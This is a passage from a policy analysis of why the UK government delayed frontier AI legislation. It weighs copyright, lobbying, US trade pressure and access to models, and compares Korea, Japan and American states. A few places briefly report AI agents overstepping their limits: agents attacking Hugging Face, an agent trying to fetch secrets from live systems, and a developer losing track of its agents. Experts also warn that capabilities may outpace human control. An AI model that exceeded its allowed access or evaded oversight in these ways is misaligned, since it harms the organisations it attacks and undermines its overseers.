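| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Probably nothing, unless the attack disrupted a service that the bill covers |
| An agent at HelmGuard tries to fetch secrets from live systems, and the company's defences stop it | Nothing compulsory, because reports of near misses are voluntary |
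| Attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits | Nothing yet, because ministers have promised only to review whether the rules should cover government services |
| A developer releases a frontier model that AISI has not tested | Nothing, unless ministers later take the powers that Smith describes |

Miller pointed out the same weakness in the words "loss of oversight", because a company that never watched what its agent was doing has no oversight to lose.

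The bill predated these events. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records MPs debating proposed new clauses on 16 June, when Starmer was still prime minister and before the attack on Hugging Face. The Lords added the AI clause in the autumn, and MPs debated it in late November. The bill had still not passed after that debate, and the government was planning the further amendment on public services.

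### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions announced that some of its online services were down, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. Three days later Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other select committees. He told them that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

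The government had not finished its investigation, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warned against treating Burnham's assessment as a forensic finding. According to the same article, the security centre had learned that recent attackers exploited known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked, but that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Those attackers were criminals using AI as a tool, whereas in the attack on Hugging Face the developer had lost track of its own agents. A law on frontier developers is aimed mainly at that loss of control, and better passwords and faster repairs do much more against criminals who use AI.

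Burnham based his larger warning on a letter he had received over the weekend from AISI's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors were concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor without people, and the successor does the same. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

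Some of their evidence came from the companies. According to a summary in the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia, they cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI's tests also showed progress speeding up. It had once found that the length of cyber task an AI system could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

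De Zoete and Burnikell thought even partial automation was dangerous, and they did not claim that full automation had arrived. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and errors they miss can affect the next generation of models. Developers also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments can find out late what the models can do.

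This last point counts against the law that Labour promised as much as for it. Testing models before public release does not cover a model that a company keeps inside its laboratory in California and uses to build the next one.

The directors acknowledged gaps in their argument. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. Their central judgement, which Burnham read to the committee, was that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the directors remained "highly uncertain".

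#### The four guardrails

Burnham's main response was international. Britain would hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wanted G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit there on 27 and 28 November of that year. He proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

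The second and third guardrails are close to the AI bill, but in Britain neither was compulsory. The standards AISI was preparing on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risks would also be voluntary. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain shouldn't need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

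Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had provided £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. These steps need no legislation and cost AI companies nothing.

The US government does not appear to have replied to the Compact by early December. Trump had already rejected Burnham's G20 plan in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block the Compact or agree only to a version that requires very little. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

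### Had a law become cheaper or more useful?

The dates do not fit well with the idea that foreign investment was holding back a law. If it was, ministers' interest in a law should have returned as the investment pledges failed. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, and AI Pathfinder's project had ended by July, but the government's work on compulsory testing reportedly lapsed in those same months. Ministers began to talk about new powers only in September, after the attack on Hugging Face.

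The change of prime minister might have mattered more, since Burnham and his new ministers had taken no credit for the pledges. But Narayan, who became the government's strongest voice on AI risk, had served under Starmer and defended the investment figures himself.

Pressure from Washington, on the other hand, had grown. Trump's negotiators renewed their threat of 100% tariffs in August, over the tax on digital services. The invented numbers from the minister's calculation show how this could cancel out the failed pledges. After the deal, the total cost of a law was 56 and the benefit 50. If the value of the investment, V, falls back from 70 to 30 while everything else stays the same, the cost becomes

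30 + 0.20×30 + 0.10×120 = 48

and the minister legislates. If the chance of retaliation, q, also rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the cost becomes

30 + 0.20×30 + 0.15×120 = 54

and the minister does not. Whether a law had really become cheaper by the autumn of 2026 depends on how seriously ministers took the tariff threats, which is not publicly known.

The rise in B, the perceived benefit, is much easier to document. Narayan's speech followed the Australian breach, and Burnham's evidence followed the attack on the benefits department and the AISI letter. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as a political issue since July. He gave Narayan some of the credit for raising his colleagues' understanding, so the incidents may have changed minds only after a minister explained them.

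The period is a poor test of the investment theory, because the deal was struggling but had not collapsed, and AI incidents kept happening. Ministers' new interest in rules does show, however, that American pressure that autumn was not strong enough to prevent all action.

### A cyber clause and an accord

Ministers chose rules that put few burdens on American developers, and they could have had ordinary reasons for doing so. The cyber bill was already before Parliament when Burnham arrived, so adding a clause took weeks. A separate AI bill would have needed drafting, consultation and a place in the legislative programme, and the government had just dissolved the department responsible. A minister who wanted to respond quickly to a hacking incident would naturally use the cyber bill already in the Lords.

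But something other than a lack of parliamentary time kept ministers from giving AISI statutory powers in the bill. Clement-Jones and Tarassenko had proposed amendments to do this, and accepting some version of them would have required little extra debate. The government had also made statutory status for AISI its policy in January 2025.

That may have been fear of Washington or of investors, but other reasons are at least as plausible. AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and its directors may have worried that developers would share less with an institute that could punish them. Ministers may not have known what standards to enforce, since AISI was still drafting them. They had also just seen that the American government could cut off AISI's supply of models. If that last reason mattered most, dependence on America still held Britain back, but it was dependence on American models more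 than on American money.

The G20 plan is hard to explain as a way of appeasing Trump, because Burnham returned to it after Trump objected. Burnham announced the plan in September, saying he would seek one set of global principles and standards to secure "transparency and access", according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian report. In November, after Trump's objection, he brought it back with more detail.

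An international accord suits a government that worries about investment, because companies would have no reason to move their data centres out of Britain to avoid its rules if other countries had the same ones. It is also the natural way to address the danger that de Zoete and Burnikell described, since Parliament can do little about research inside an American laboratory. But a British duty to test models would not have obstructed the Compact, and Burnham could have cited that duty as an example when he asked other countries to accept independent checks.

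Ministers will face much the same choice again when they write the regulations under the cyber bill. They will have to decide whether to require information from developers or only from the power companies and hospitals that use their models. Parliament can reject regulations but cannot normally amend them, so the peers who wanted more could only vote for or against what ministers propose.

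## What else explains the missing law?

Ministers had reasons unrelated to American data centres for putting off a frontier AI law. In 2025 they were fighting the House of Lords over copyright. They also had other bills to pass, met AI companies often, were unsure what the law should contain, and may have feared that developers would keep new models out of Britain. Of these, the copyright dispute best explains the long delay that began in June 2025. But South Korea and several American states passed frontier AI laws despite some of the same difficulties.

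### Copyright

In late 2024 the government consulted on letting developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and said it preferred this option. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). Their allies in the Lords then tried to make AI developers disclose more about the works they trained on, through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about how organisations use and share data. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2025), peers put the disclosure duty back into the bill on 12 May 2025 and MPs removed it two days later. Peers rewrote it, and MPs rejected it again on 22 May. By then it was the only dispute still holding up the bill.

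The two Houses eventually compromised. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of its four options, and a report on how developers use copyrighted works, by 18 March 2026.

Kyle announced his wider AI bill, covering copyright as well as safety, less than three weeks after the vote of 22 May. He had a practical reason to combine them. Peers had just added copyright amendments to a bill about data, so they would surely have tried to do the same with a bill about AI, and even a narrow bill on testing could have become a bill about copyright.

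This also explains why, that November, ministers told the Lords they could not decide on a bill until the copyright talks finished. They had promised a report by March and did not want Parliament to settle the question first.

This explanation is less convincing for the months before and after. The consultation was already controversial in February 2025, but the Labour sources who explained that month's delay blamed Washington. In its March 2026 report, the government gave up the opt-out as its preferred option, but it left the AI bill out of the King's Speech that spring. It could have gone back to Kyle's short bill at any point if it had accepted the risk of another fight with the Lords. Bundling an agreed measure with a disputed one is also a good way to delay the agreed one without abandoning it, though there is no evidence that Kyle meant to do that.

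### Time and priority

The parliamentary session that opened in July 2024 lasted almost two years and had a crowded programme. A bill without a place in that programme had to wait for a gap or the next King's Speech. Ministers also kept changing. Kendall inherited the bill from Kyle after fourteen months, and Burnham abolished her department ten months later. A new minister has to learn the subject and then decide whether a predecessor's bill is worth a fight with colleagues.

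Burnham started with less interest in AI than either of them. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

But Kyle missed his own deadlines while he was still in the job, and his first version of the bill was short. Parliament found time for the cyber bill and for the data bill, even though the data bill went back and forth repeatedly between the two Houses. South Korea's National Assembly passed a much broader AI law in December 2024, the same month it impeached the president.

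A shortage of time therefore mostly means that ministers gave the bill a low priority. They very likely did, but this explanation is incomplete because they may have done so for any of the other reasons, including fear of losing investment.

### Lobbying

AI companies could have persuaded ministers to drop the law without building or threatening anything. Fairfield's instrumental power works through expertise and access to officials, and AI companies had plenty of both. After the Paris summit, Computing's *IT Essentials* column remarked on how many meetings Kyle had held with large technology firms, citing a report in The Times that he had met executives from companies including Amazon, Google and Meta. It also quoted a Labour source who had told the Guardian that the AI bill was "properly in the background".

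The access continued under Burnham. Politico's Andrew McDonald, quoted in The Week, wrote that Narayan had kept his "good standing with the tech industry" as he rose. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before he warned MPs about AI in November 2026. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research and asked what governments should be doing. A prime minister worried about AI ought to make those calls, but they also show how much the government relies on the companies to tell it how dangerous their products are.

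A minister drafting a law for nine developers would have had to meet them anyway, so the number of meetings is weak evidence that they influenced him. There is no public record of what the companies asked Kyle to do about the bill. They didn't always win, since musicians, authors and publishers defeated the opt-out plan, which would have helped AI developers.

Nothing known about the lobbying explains the timing of the delays either. Technology companies had good access to Kyle both in December 2024, when he was promising MPs a bill, and in 2025, when he was postponing it. Lobbying could still have contributed to every delay.

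### Doubts about early rules

Ministers may have meant it when they said it would be wrong to rush. Britain had its own tradition of caution about regulating AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the British approach as less cautious than the European Union's but more willing to address risks than that of the United States. After years in this middle position, the government could have hesitated to legislate even without the prospect of American data centres.

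The speed of the technology is the best argument for waiting. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament in September, cited AISI tests in which the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, models could complete tasks about 18 times as long as in December 2024, when Kyle described his bill 21 months before the statement. The newest models were well ahead of the trend. A law written around the dangers of 2024 might have barely covered agents that work for days without supervision.

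The EU's experience gave ministers another reason for caution. In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Dr Trein, one of the researchers, called the EU's system "so heavy and politically costly" that adjusting it to new evidence had proved difficult. He preferred the approach of American states, which pass concrete rules to address particular problems and can copy what works elsewhere. However, his argument supports small laws like the one Labour had promised.

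South Korea shows what can go wrong with an early law. In November 2026 a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, complained that it was unclear who owed which duties under the new Korean act, and that the country lacked good procedures for establishing liability when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Legislators in 2024 had apparently not thought enough about agents. Korea can improve this imperfect law, however. Ten days before Kang spoke, the country's AI strategy council had decided to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

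Doubts about the law's content also don't explain why Kyle sounded so sure in December 2024. Parliament could require companies to let AISI test their models without deciding what a safe model looks like, and companies had already agreed to the tests. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, was confident enough to go much further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and of compulsory incident reporting.

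The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It also wanted a regulator separate from AISI, with power to pause risky training and prohibit a model's release. It based its case on growth, calculating from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and arguing that businesses would adopt the technology faster if they trusted it. Hard questions might justify a delay on some of the ten gaps, such as liability, but not on access to models, because Kyle had already worked out how he wanted to provide for it.

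### Losing access to new models

A developer that disliked British rules could release its next model everywhere except Britain. This would hurt more people than a cancelled data centre, because every business and public service that wanted the model would have to do without it.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared EU and UK release dates with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26).

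The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases they found. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The regulation was mostly data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. Figueiredo (2026) also emphasised this in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

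The fear had some basis, since rules do delay models, but the delays were rarely serious for Britain. It never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU once waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers had API access on the same day as Americans.

Britain and the EU also have similar data protection laws, yet the EU missed out on more releases. The researchers put this down to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance on what the law required. A British testing duty with clear instructions might therefore cause few delays.

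The study can't settle the matter, because Britain had no frontier AI law whose effects the researchers could observe. The EU's rules for general-purpose models came into force only in August 2025, ten months before the data end, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers judged the causes of delayed and withheld releases from public sources, and their report did not go through formal peer review. Rates also varied widely between companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the overall rates probably exaggerate the risk from the other three. On the other hand, the rates count a minor variant the same as a flagship, and losing one flagship could matter more than losing ten variants.

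The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Delays to model releases became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then the larger danger was US export controls, which had caused Anthropic to pull its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. Ministers who feared for Britain's access in the autumn of 2026 had good reason, but those controls were not a response to any British law. That fear also came too late to explain why legislation was delayed in 2025.

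### Polling

Nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator in YouGov's 2025 polling. For a minister weighing a law, that support should have increased the benefits or reduced the domestic drawbacks. It is therefore hard to argue that ministers were afraid of voters, and the missing law is more puzzling under every other explanation.

Probably many people supported a law but didn't care much about it. A musician who might lose income to an AI model writes to a member of the House of Lords, and a company that might have to delay a product asks to meet the minister. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs a regulator usually does neither. Ministers did act when a large group of voters cared strongly, as parents did about social media. Frontier AI became that kind of issue only in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real organisations.

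South Korea's government had an AI problem that the public already understood. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that police recorded 3,411 online sexual crimes in a crackdown from November 2024 to October 2025, and that 35.2% of them involved deepfakes. The Korean act requires companies to label AI-generated content and places duties on the developers of the most powerful models. British ministers instead dealt with chatbots and children through online safety law, which left the AI bill to address a danger that few voters had encountered.

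### Japan and South Korea

Japan signed its own Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States on 28 October 2025, and South Korea signed one a day later. McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that neither is legally binding.

The Japanese text resembles the British one. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two governments say they intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which should help other countries adopt AI technology led by Japan and the United States. They also want to understand each other's AI guidelines, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable". This comes closer to regulatory alignment than anything in the British memorandum. But the Japanese memorandum took effect on signature and does not depend on progress in trade talks.

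Japan has no binding frontier AI law either, but that is weak evidence of its deal's effect. Five months before the deal, the Japanese parliament had passed an AI law without penalties, so the government had already chosen a voluntary approach.

South Korea is a better test because its parliament had chosen to regulate AI. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), American officials would work with Korea to "reduce operational burdens for technology companies" and digital platforms, and to remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. The two countries' AI institutes would work together mainly on measurement and standards. The British deal contains no commitment as pointed as the one on reducing burdens.

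Korea nevertheless put its AI Basic Act into force on 22 January 2026, less than three months after signing. The act covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act* explains that the developer must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor it and respond to incidents. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea. Officials expected that duty to apply to only a handful of firms, such as Google and OpenAI, so Washington could have called it discriminatory.

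There is no sign that Washington punished Korea for its AI act. A month after the act took effect, the two governments agreed to set up a working group to carry out their technology deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). In its 2026 list of trade barriers, which St. Louis analysed, the US government named the EU's AI Act, but its complaint about Korean AI policy concerned public procurement.

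The act may have drawn no complaints because it requires so little. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company pays only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions, and believed that no existing model met the criteria for the frontier duties. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that Amazon's cloud business praised Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year. The same article linked weaker AI investment to rules that differ from country to country, which suggests that a large investor can accept a mild law if other countries have similar ones.

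Korea also differs from Britain in ways that made a law easier to pass. Its parliament passed the act before Trump took office. Korea also has its own developers, including LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a frontier AI programme from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Under its trade deal, as described in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), Korea is to invest $350 billion in the United States, and most of its goods face a tariff of at least 15%. Korea therefore had as much reason as Britain to fear tariffs, but its AI plans did not rely on similar American investment pledges.

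Korea's proposed law on online platforms fared worse. Washington objected to it during the trade talks, and The Free Press Journal's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea’s Push For New Laws* (2025) reported that those concerns were delaying it. Korea had promised that American companies would "not face unnecessary barriers" in its digital services laws. ITIF (2025), an American think tank that opposes the platform law, argued that Korea should therefore drop it, and mentioned reports that Trump might retaliate with tariffs if Korea went ahead.

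Washington may care more about platforms than about frontier AI, but American pressure seems to work better on bills than on enacted laws. Korea had already passed its AI act while its platform law was still a proposal. Britain likewise kept its digital tax, which was already law, while its AI bill made no progress.

### American states

California has far more AI capital than Britain, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters there. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, still signed a frontier AI law on 29 September 2025, eleven days after Starmer and Trump signed their deal. This is evidence against the idea that governments with more to lose regulate less. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. New York's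 takes effect in 2027, and the state had begun registering companies by mid-November 2026, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

Industry pressure probably weakened California's law but did not prevent it. A year before signing the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that many of the state's companies had opposed. Kyle's bill would have required developers to submit models to the government before release, but California's law does not.

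California is also in an unusually strong position to regulate AI companies, because they would find it hard to leave the engineers and investors around San Francisco. A company considering a data centre in Northumberland can build it in Norway instead. Unlike Britain, American states don't have to fear US tariffs. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York's governor signed her state's law later that month.

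The American laws should have made a British one less costly for developers. A company that already writes a safety plan and reports incidents for California could send much the same documents to the British government. From late 2025, ministers could have copied those duties and told investors that they were asking for little new. By November 2026, Australia, which also wants American data centres, had begun work on compulsory risk assessments and incident reports.

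### Which explanations fit best?

The table ranks the five explanations by how well they fit four dates and the experience of other places.

| Explanation | February 2025: first reported delay | June 2025: a wider, later bill | November 2025: no date | Autumn 2026: no testing duty | Other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copyright | Partly | Well | Well | Poorly | Well; American states cannot rewrite copyright law, which is federal |
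| 2. Low priority and changes of minister | Partly | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly; Korea found time in a crisis |
| 3. Doubts about early rules | Poorly | Partly | Partly | Well | Poorly; others started with light rules |
| 4. Lobbying | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Partly | Poorly; California passed a law anyway |
| 5. Losing access to models | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Unclear; Korea's frontier duties covered no model when they began |

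The order of the first two explanations is debatable. Copyright comes first because ministers named it as a reason at the time and its dates closely match the delay. Low priority could explain almost any delay, so it is hard to disprove and therefore less useful.

Lobbying could rank higher among the explanations if officials' notes showed that companies had asked Kyle to postpone the bill. So could doubts about early rules, if the drafts showed that officials could not agree on what to require.

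The wish not to provoke the Trump administration fits the February 2025 delay better than any of the five other explanations. But that delay was nominally only a few months, and the copyright dispute is a better fit for the longer delay announced in June.
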